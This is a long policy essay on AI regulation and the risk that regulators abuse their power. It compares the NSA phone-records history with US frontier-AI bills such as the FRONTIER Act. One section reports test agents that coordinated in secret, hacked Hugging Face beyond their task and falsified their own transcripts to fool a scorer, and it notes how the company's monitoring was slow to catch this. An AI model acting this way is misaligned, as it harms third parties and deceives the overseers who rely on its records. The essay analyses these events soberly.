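
### Nine years of telephone records

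The National Security Agency (NSA) was able to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk for years mainly because it did so in secret. It began in October 2001 on the president's orders alone. In May 2006 the government moved the programme under the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side, accepted that nearly everyone's call records were relevant. Its orders covered which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. The court did not issue a full opinion explaining this reading of the law until August 2013.

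A newspaper reported on the collection in 2006, but officials would not confirm it. Members of Congress could learn about it in classified briefings. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be angry when they discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. They could not disclose the interpretation, and Congress renewed the provision anyway.

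The secret court did not fully understand the programme either. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, only about 1,900 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The agency explained that no one person had a complete technical understanding of the system, which was conventional software with no modern AI. In the Miller Center excerpt, Deeks writes that intelligence officials misinformed the court because they had misunderstood the NSA's tools, and she expects neural networks to make such errors common.

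In June 2013 the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked to the press a secret surveillance court order for the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. Congress banned such bulk collection the next month, and the NSA stopped in November.

The public learned how the government was using the law seven years after the 2006 order. Congress then took two years to decide what to do, and its decision took effect about six months later. Machine speed caused almost none of that delay. The fifth premise therefore emphasizes speed too much and secrecy too little, although an automated executive branch can be both faster and more secretive if it has fewer employees who might leak.

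Ending the programme did not undo all of its harm. In 2020 another appeals court agreed that the collection had been illegal but upheld the convictions of the four men who had challenged it. Congress also grants powers faster than it withdraws them. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The reform reduced secrecy because Congress required officials to review the court's important opinions and publish what they could. Faiza Patel says these opinions have helped the public judge whether agencies obeyed the rules, and she thinks the government could reveal more about its national-security AI than people usually assume.

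### Records, AI tools and waiting periods

Automation could make some abuses easier to discover, because AI systems can log the instructions they receive, though the executive branch could classify the logs. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the government's AI could send automatic updates to congressional committees, report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders, but these are still research questions.

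Overseers can also use AI. Caputo imagines congressional staff asking an AI system which assumptions produced an agency's cost estimate, and how different assumptions would change it. Speaking to Qureshi, Hadshar recommended that legislators, courts and investigative journalists have access to frontier models, not just the executive branch. She also expects the pace of change to force judges and journalists to rely on AI to choose what they read, and those systems may be biased.

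There is little evidence so far that legislatures or courts use AI for oversight. In September 2025 the House of Representatives announced that it would give staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, but Copilot is a general office assistant. That year, two federal judges withdrew rulings with serious errors and later explained that their staff had used AI to draft them. Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* proposes reviving or replacing it so that legislators depend less on lobbyists and the executive branch for technical advice.

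Many abuses of power, such as imprisoning thousands of opponents, still require slow physical work that other people would notice. Speed is a greater danger when officials can act entirely by computer, for example by freezing bank accounts or cancelling visas.

A legislature can require a waiting period for acts like those. US law already makes the president notify Congress 15 or 30 days before most large arms sales. It also lets the president skip the wait by declaring an emergency, as Trump did in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A deadline can also prevent officials from stalling. Asterisk supports a bill under which an AI whistleblower could go to a federal court if the Department of Labor had not decided the case within 180 days.

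A mandatory delay would be dangerous for a system that protects the power grid. It would do much less harm if an agency wanted to cancel 100,000 visas on the advice of an AI system, and a two-week wait would give the people affected time to find a lawyer.

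## The dangers of leaving AI without a regulator

Supporters of an AI regulator worry about what happens if no public body has clear authority over the technology. One LessWrong reader replied to Tabarrok that people who want rules for AI know well how often regulation goes wrong, but want it anyway because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

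Supporters of AI regulation make three separate arguments: that AI can cause disasters that markets and lawsuits will not prevent, that a few companies may gain power that nobody can check, and that without a statute, officials will control AI anyway, through improvised decisions and favouritism.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

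OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but could install software through a shared service. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began using that service to leave messages for other agents.

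*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained that way, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked.

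Some agents looked for clues on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one found working login details left exposed online. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They gained nothing from it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get around.

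The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The false entries were all small tests, apparently aimed at the scorer and not at people, but they could also have fooled a human supervisor reading the transcripts.

OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed such messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what the messages meant. The company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

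### What markets and lawsuits can do

The damage was small. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The incident matters more as evidence about developers' incentives. Customers usually punish a company whose product harms them, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing, and the harm fell on another business. Patel concedes that a developer that spends more on isolation and monitoring may also fall behind rivals that spend less.

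OpenAI responded without a regulator's order. It invited the investigators in and paused some of its training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. But the company decided for itself how long to pause and which repairs were good enough.

Lawsuits are slower. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If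 OpenAI is right, that is a reason for a rule binding all of those companies.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, roughly the value of the free computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used in their investigation. The total could be far larger if the judge counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

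Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies. Constantin also notes that the European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability works well if the victim can prove what caused the harm and the company can pay for it. After an engineered pandemic, both conditions might fail. Product liability also fits the Hugging Face case badly, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

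A regulator that only approved releases would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test such a regulator would require. The incident is better evidence for security rules inside AI companies than for licences to sell their products.

### Companies that nobody can check

Amodei points out that companies have sometimes captured governments or behaved like them, citing the East India Company. It began as a trading firm, raised its own army and came to rule much of India. The British Parliament tightened its control over the company in stages from 1773 and ended its rule in 1858. The Crown then governed India directly, so Indians still had a ruler they had not chosen. The example supports limits on corporate power, but it also shows why some people don't want the state to take over that power.

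Even Dean Ball, a leading sceptic of AI regulation, worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach valuations of $50 trillion, as Wiblin noted when introducing an interview with him. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so its valuation would have to grow about 52-fold to reach that level.

A company could gain power over governments well before that. If hospitals, tax offices and armed forces all depended on its models, it could win concessions by threatening to withdraw them. It could also keep its best models for itself, as in the coup through exclusive access that the Forethought researchers describe. Public inspectors would make it harder to do this in secret. Kahn reports that Britain is already studying the effects of losing access to the leading American models. But the US government's order in June helped prompt that study, so the British have to worry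 about American officials as well as American companies.

Companies cannot arrest people or collect taxes, and their customers can leave as long as the industry stays competitive enough to offer good alternatives. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running the best models takes so much computing, but he doesn't expect only one or a few companies to survive.

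### Control without a statute

The third argument starts from June, when officials improvised an order from export law that took two models offline. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, expects more such improvisation without legislation. He writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the government can regulate AI companies effectively only through "ad hoc legal contortions", which leave the companies exposed to officials' changing moods. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

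Some AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation later called his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico.

A statute could give companies a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. A developer that met the standard would have less need to stay on good terms with officials. People who fear concentrated power should therefore find this the most persuasive of the three arguments.

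The case for a regulator has two weaknesses. First, a new statute protects companies only if it also limits the government's older powers, as the supply-chain dispute showed. Second, improvised orders attract attention because they look irregular, as the June order did to members of both parties in Congress. If an agency had refused Fable a licence through its normal procedure, fewer people might have noticed, and the model might have stayed offline for longer.

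### The charge of hypocrisy

During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), who had spent years calling for more oversight of frontier AI, replied in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*

Wiblin argued that Andreessen had reduced a complicated subject to a single scale from less government control to more. A person can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers, or believe that cities should decide where housing goes and still oppose a mayor who blocks all of it. Similarly, a person can want public oversight of how companies train dangerous models without accepting an order to help with mass surveillance.

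He also doubted that a fear of dangerous AI explained the department's behaviour. Officials with that fear would have proposed legislation and dealt with the whole industry. Instead, the department punished one company, then accepted the same contract termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should control the armed forces. Wiblin accepted that elected leaders should make military decisions, but argued that democracy does not require private citizens to supply whatever the government demands. He cited a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies' limits on military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants.

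This is an adequate reply to Andreessen, because the two positions are consistent. But Patel objects on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the rules Anthropic wants would give the government more power to apply the kind of pressure Anthropic suffered. Consistency doesn't resolve that objection, because acting on one position can still make the other harder to defend.

In Wiblin's example, the fire chief can demand bribes only because the city gave the chief power over the streets. The city accepts that risk because fires are common, everyone can see a closed street, and the mayor can dismiss a corrupt chief. An AI regulator, by contrast, would guard against disasters that are rare or have never happened, and it could pressure a developer in private. The president might also dismiss the regulator's head for refusing to abuse its power.

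Wiblin is right that the terms of a government's involvement matter, but those terms have to hold even when officials want to break them. Some powers are much more useful to such officials than others. A duty to publish test results would have given Hegseth almost nothing to threaten Anthropic with, whereas a licensing agency could have refused to license its next model.

### Amodei and the "DMV for AI"

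Until 2026, Amodei mostly supported disclosure laws, including SB 53 in California and similar bills in New York and Illinois. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and medicines. Under his proposal, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report accidents promptly. He thinks stricter rules may be necessary if AI later becomes more like weapons-grade nuclear material.

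Amodei admits that rigid rules can fail. Anthropic has found that low-value requirements in its own voluntary safety policy can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, and a law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy.

Sacks calls the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage because, he says, it will not accept the same limits. He also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture through rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. In September he told CBS News that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

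Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. China already makes public AI services pass a government assessment before launch, which also weakens the point about China, though the assessment is largely meant to control political content. The danger of queues is more serious, because a developer whose model is out of date within months could lose most of the model's value to a delay that an aircraft manufacturer would hardly notice.

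Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. By October the disagreement had narrowed. Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026), but he objected that it would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Leading models now use roughly 100 times as many (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026), which supports his objection because the bill would cover models well below the frontier.

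Both men have something to gain. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules could burden its competitors, and a statute could protect it from another sudden order, but they would also slow its own releases. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups that might have to pay for compliance. He also has a political interest in defending the administration he served. His defence of the June order is in tension with his objection to an agency that makes models wait for approval.

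### Measures in order of power

The choice is wider than an approval agency or nothing. The main proposals run from the least power for officials to the most:

| Measure | What officials could do | Safety it should buy |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Punish a company that hides tests or accidents | Early warning |
| Audits | Enter a company and examine its models and records | An independent check on its claims |
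| Licensing | Keep a model off the market | Prevention before release |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | Track, and perhaps stop, large-scale computing | Detection of secret training |
| State monopoly | Decide who may build or use advanced AI | An end to races between companies |

Disclosure gives a hostile official little to threaten a company with, and it might have brought more of OpenAI's incidents to light. But it does not stop accidents by itself. California's SB 53 was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

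The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows what a voluntary audit can achieve. They spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts and praised the company's openness. But OpenAI set the period they could study and had the right to remove confidential information from their report. Their remit did not cover whether its safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. They also admit that, while drafting the report, they considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, an invitation that an auditor with legal powers would not need. METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

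Most fears about concentrating state power apply to licensing and stricter forms of regulation, because a licensing agency can stop a company from doing business simply by not acting on its application. To prevent another Hugging Face incident, a licence would also have to cover training and internal testing, which would involve officials directly in a developer's research.

Licences achieve little if a developer can train a model in secret, so some people want governments to track advanced chips and large data centres. A simple register of owners would give officials less power than a licence. Monitoring ranks above licensing here because stricter versions would let officials inspect what people run on their chips, or switch the chips off. Universities, film studios and cloud companies use many of the same chips, so officials would gain power over them as well as over AI developers.

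A government with a monopoly on AI could slow development without worrying about commercial rivals, although it would still compete with other countries. But there would be no outside company left that might refuse an illegal order. Patel objects that "nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence", and sees no reason to expect the Pentagon or the White House to do it better than companies.

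### A comparison with invented numbers

A regulator is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. Suppose that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r*, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss *C*. Suppose also that it raises the chance of a consolidation of power by *a*, and that this would cause a loss *P*. Leaving aside ordinary costs such as paperwork, the regulator is worthwhile if:

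*r* × *C* > *a* × *P*

Every number in this table is invented. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| Assumption | *r* | *C* | *a* | *P* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 100 | 1% | 100 | +1.0 |
| The regulator misses more dangers | 0.8% | 100 | 1% | 100 | −0.2 |
| Officials can abuse the law more easily | 2% | 100 | 2.5% | 100 | −0.5 |
| A consolidation of power lasts longer | 2% | 100 | 1% | 250 | −0.5 |
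| The law replaces improvised powers | 2% | 100 | −0.5% | 100 | +2.5 |

A change of one or two percentage points is enough to reverse the answer. The last row represents the argument that a statute would restrain officials, in which case *a* is negative and the regulator reduces both risks.

The comparison can also mislead a legislature that considers only one measure. Suppose the starting case describes licensing, and that audits would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.2 per cent and raise the chance of consolidation by 0.1 per cent. Audits would then have a net benefit of 1.1, so licensing would be better than no regulator but slightly worse than audits.

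No AI catastrophe has happened, and no government has consolidated power through an AI regulator of this kind, so the probability of either cannot be estimated from past cases. Even if a decade passed without a disaster, nobody could tell whether the regulator had prevented one or none would have happened anyway. Expert guesses differ too widely to substitute for data. In the debate over Tabarrok's post, Richard Ngo distinguished people who put the chance of catastrophe at around 10 per cent from those who put it above 80 per cent.

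The harm from an AI disaster is hard to compare with the harm from an overly powerful state, since the first may be mostly deaths and the second a loss of freedom over several generations. The two risks are also connected, because a disaster could frighten a legislature into granting far broader powers than a regulator would have had.

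## Legal limits on the regulator and on the government's own AI

When a legislature creates an AI regulator, it can write limits on the regulator's officials into the law. Dean Ball's example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. In his Hyperdimensional post on the June order, he imagined a country with a large drug industry and no such agency. A company there warns that its new cancer drug is lethal slightly above the normal dose. The government offers voluntary safety checks, but the company releases the drug without them. After a few patients are hospitalized, the government bans the drug indefinitely. Nobody can tell whether the government wants the company to fix that side effect, fix every side effect, or apologize.

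The real FDA cannot behave like that because its statute lists the grounds for refusing a drug, the agency must explain a refusal in detail and in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball values the FDA's procedures because they protect private companies from politicians' impulses, though he does not think the agency is perfect and does not want an "FDA for AI".

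The FDA's history partly supports him. In December 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge could compare her reasons with the findings of the agency's scientists, and in April 2013 he called her decision politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. The procedure exposed the interference, but it took 16 months, and an AI model can be out of date by then.

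The comparison is weaker in two other ways. Scientists broadly agree on how to run a drug trial but not on how to test AI, so the listed grounds would leave officials more room for judgement. An agency can also avoid giving reasons by never reaching a decision. A deadline solves that problem but makes the process somewhat less safe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which federal experts must test a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release it if the experts miss their deadline. This would give officials little power to abuse, but the tests would matter only if the government had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model.

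### What counts as a catastrophe

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the US bill closest to Ball's model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of an AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

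- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get publicly;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or a user.

Patel's imaginary official could not use this definition against a model that criticises tariffs. The official would also struggle to use it against a model that refuses to compile files on protesters, because the refusal would cause no deaths. A refusal that led to deaths during a military operation might still count as evading a user's control, unless the bill excluded open refusals.

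A narrow definition also leaves some dangers outside the law. This definition might not cover an AI system that stole $10,000 from each of a million people, if a court treated each theft as a separate incident.

The word "imminent" restrains officials less than it seems to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". An official may therefore need to show only that a risk exists now, even if any disaster is years away, and the bill sets no minimum probability. Regulators could spend years settling such terms. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

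### Large companies instead of models

Most proposals, including SB 1047, determine which models they cover by how much computing was used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that this is a poor guide to danger. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. They also list questions about what to count, such as whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and officials would then have a reason to inspect their training.

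Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. That would make the events in Ball's story about state schools less likely, because officials could not bring a small maker of tutoring software under the law by changing a technical threshold. A large developer might try to divide its spending among several companies, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one.

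A small company with a dangerous model is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the leading developers. They write that strict controls on who may possess powerful models might then be necessary, but would seriously threaten personal liberty. Their approach also has officials supervise only five to ten American companies, and a group that small is easy to pressure.

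The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a tenth of what the leading models now use. Duties increase once a company and its affiliates have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, and increase again at $10 billion. Each tier also has a minimum revenue. Officials may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so they would lack the discretion that worried Ball in SB 1047.

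Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The spending tiers do limit a small company's paperwork, but they don't protect it from the power to suspend a model, which is the power officials could most easily abuse. That power applies to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever it spends.

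### When a judge sees the case

A legislature can require officials to get a court order before they block a model, or let them act first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, takes the first approach. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

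The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach:

1. The Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order on the developer, and it takes effect at once. The Secretary needs only a preliminary view that the risk exists. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. Within three days, the Secretary sends Congress a copy. The Secretary does not have to publish it.
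3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must disclose the evidence and prove the case, but may choose the official who runs the hearing.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order repeatedly after making new findings.
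5. Once a final order exists, the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

Before the final order, a court may hear only a claim that this part of the Act, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions, the kind of claim Anthropic won before Judge Lin.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could keep a model offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June order lasted, before any judge examined the evidence. Suppose a company earns $65 billion a year, Anthropic's annual rate in August, and the blocked model brings in a quarter of that. A 45-day order would cost the company about $2 billion. A company facing that loss might agree to almost any demand. Disobeying the order would risk fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for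 a wilful violation.

The procedure would still be much better than what happened in June. An order would have to describe the danger and, unlike the letter to Anthropic, state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions.

Requiring officials to go to court before they act protects companies better, because an official who is bluffing would have to produce evidence within days. But a dangerous model would stay online while the judge considered the case. A legislature could reduce that danger by letting officials act without court approval for the first 72 hours. Neither arrangement helps much if judges accept whatever the government says about national security, as the D.C. Circuit largely did in the supply-chain case.

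Officials might also avoid the procedure by using an older law. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order made for that reason, and the order would be unenforceable. No other part of the bill does more to prevent improvised control. But this protection depends on the reason officials give. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic concerned military supply chains, and Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, so each could argue that his order had a different purpose.

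The bill also lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular "categories of persons". This power makes sense if only some users are dangerous, but it would also let the Secretary keep a model from the public while federal agencies went on using it.

### Expiry dates

An order that expires unless renewed cannot stay in force because officials forgot about it, and a company can get its product back without winning a lawsuit. The benefit depends on who can renew the order. Presidents have kept some national emergencies going for decades by signing a notice each year. A Secretary of Commerce might similarly renew an order with a form that repeats the previous finding, although the FRONTIER Act requires each renewal to rest on the facts at that time. A rule that only Congress could renew an order after, say, six months would be much harder for one official to get around.

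The same rule would be risky if the danger lasted. Congress has let useful protections lapse because its members could not agree in time. In July 2023, for example, it did not renew the programme under which federal officials checked that high-risk chemical plants were secure against terrorists.

An expiry date can also apply to the whole law, so that legislators have to reconsider powers they granted when they knew less about AI. The FRONTIER Act has no such date.

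### Competing private verifiers

The fifth limit would take technical judgements away from politicians. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whose work inspired Ball's, separates questions that voters should decide from questions about how to carry out their decisions. Voters, through their representatives, can decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. Private bodies that compete for business and answer to a public authority would then work out how to measure that risk.

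Ball applies this distinction to two disputes about Fable in his Hyperdimensional post. Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken the model's answers to AI researchers raised a question of fairness, which politicians are well suited to settle. How serious a weakness Amazon had found was a technical question. An independent verifier might have answered it better than White House officials did, or at least given them an answer they would have had to contradict openly.

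Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer in the top spending tier would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see the developer's records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Companies would prefer lenient verifiers, so competition could reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave their highest grades to investments that later collapsed. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and federal auditors to report on it every year.

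The bill does much less to make verifiers independent of the government. An under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license them, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or the models it had approved failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Both grounds are matters of judgement, so a president who wanted a rival's model off the market could put pressure on the verifier by threatening its licence, much as the FCC pressed ABC.

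Anthropic's draft avoids that problem because, according to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence. But then almost anyone could become an evaluator, including someone who promised to approve everything. As a compromise, officials could be allowed to refuse or revoke a licence only for listed reasons and with a court's prior approval, which would apply Ball's drug-approval model to the verifiers themselves.

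### The American proposals

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The main proposals on frontier models differ most in who could stop one:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Required finding | Role of the courts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | In effect the Energy Department, by delaying its tests | None, since every covered model needs testing | Presumably ordinary lawsuits against an agency | Not passed |
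| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Apparently nobody | None | Apparently limited to penalties | A draft, whose sponsors later introduced the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review after a final order | Not passed |
| Senate draft, September | The government, with details undecided | That the model is unsafe | A company could challenge the decision | No agreed bill |
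| Anthropic's draft, October | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Approval in advance | Under revision |

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials could hold up a model by testing it slowly, without having to call it dangerous, which makes this the proposal most open to the quiet pressure that Patel fears. It is also the one most likely to catch a dangerous model before anyone can use it.

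Obernolte and Trahan first published a much longer text, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, as a discussion draft in June. The draft would require developers to publish safety reports, report accidents and accept audits by licensed verifiers, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The verifiers would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the centre's director.

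That draft gave officials relatively little to threaten a company with, which is why some safety advocates disliked it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said that Congress should not pass it as written, and wanted somewhat stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, added the power to suspend a model.

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care", which would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known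 major risks* that federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release. Stan (2026) described this in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* as a right for the company to challenge the decision, which would be a weaker limit than requiring officials to get a judge's approval first.

None of the five proposals seems to have become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that eleven other AI measures had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In October the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published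 a separate framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### State governments as a check

Several of these proposals would override state AI laws. Supporters want one national standard instead of fifty. But state governments are a check on the federal government, because a president cannot dismiss a governor or a state attorney general. If only federal officials supervise frontier models, a president who controls those officials can protect a friendly developer as easily as punish a hostile one.

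The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the targets are laws in California, New York and Illinois. This override has no expiry date, whereas the one in the June draft would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

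In return, the bill would let state attorneys general receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They could therefore act against a company that the White House preferred to leave alone. But they could do little for a company that the White House was treating unfairly, because they would have no power over the emergency orders.

### Bans and congressional approval

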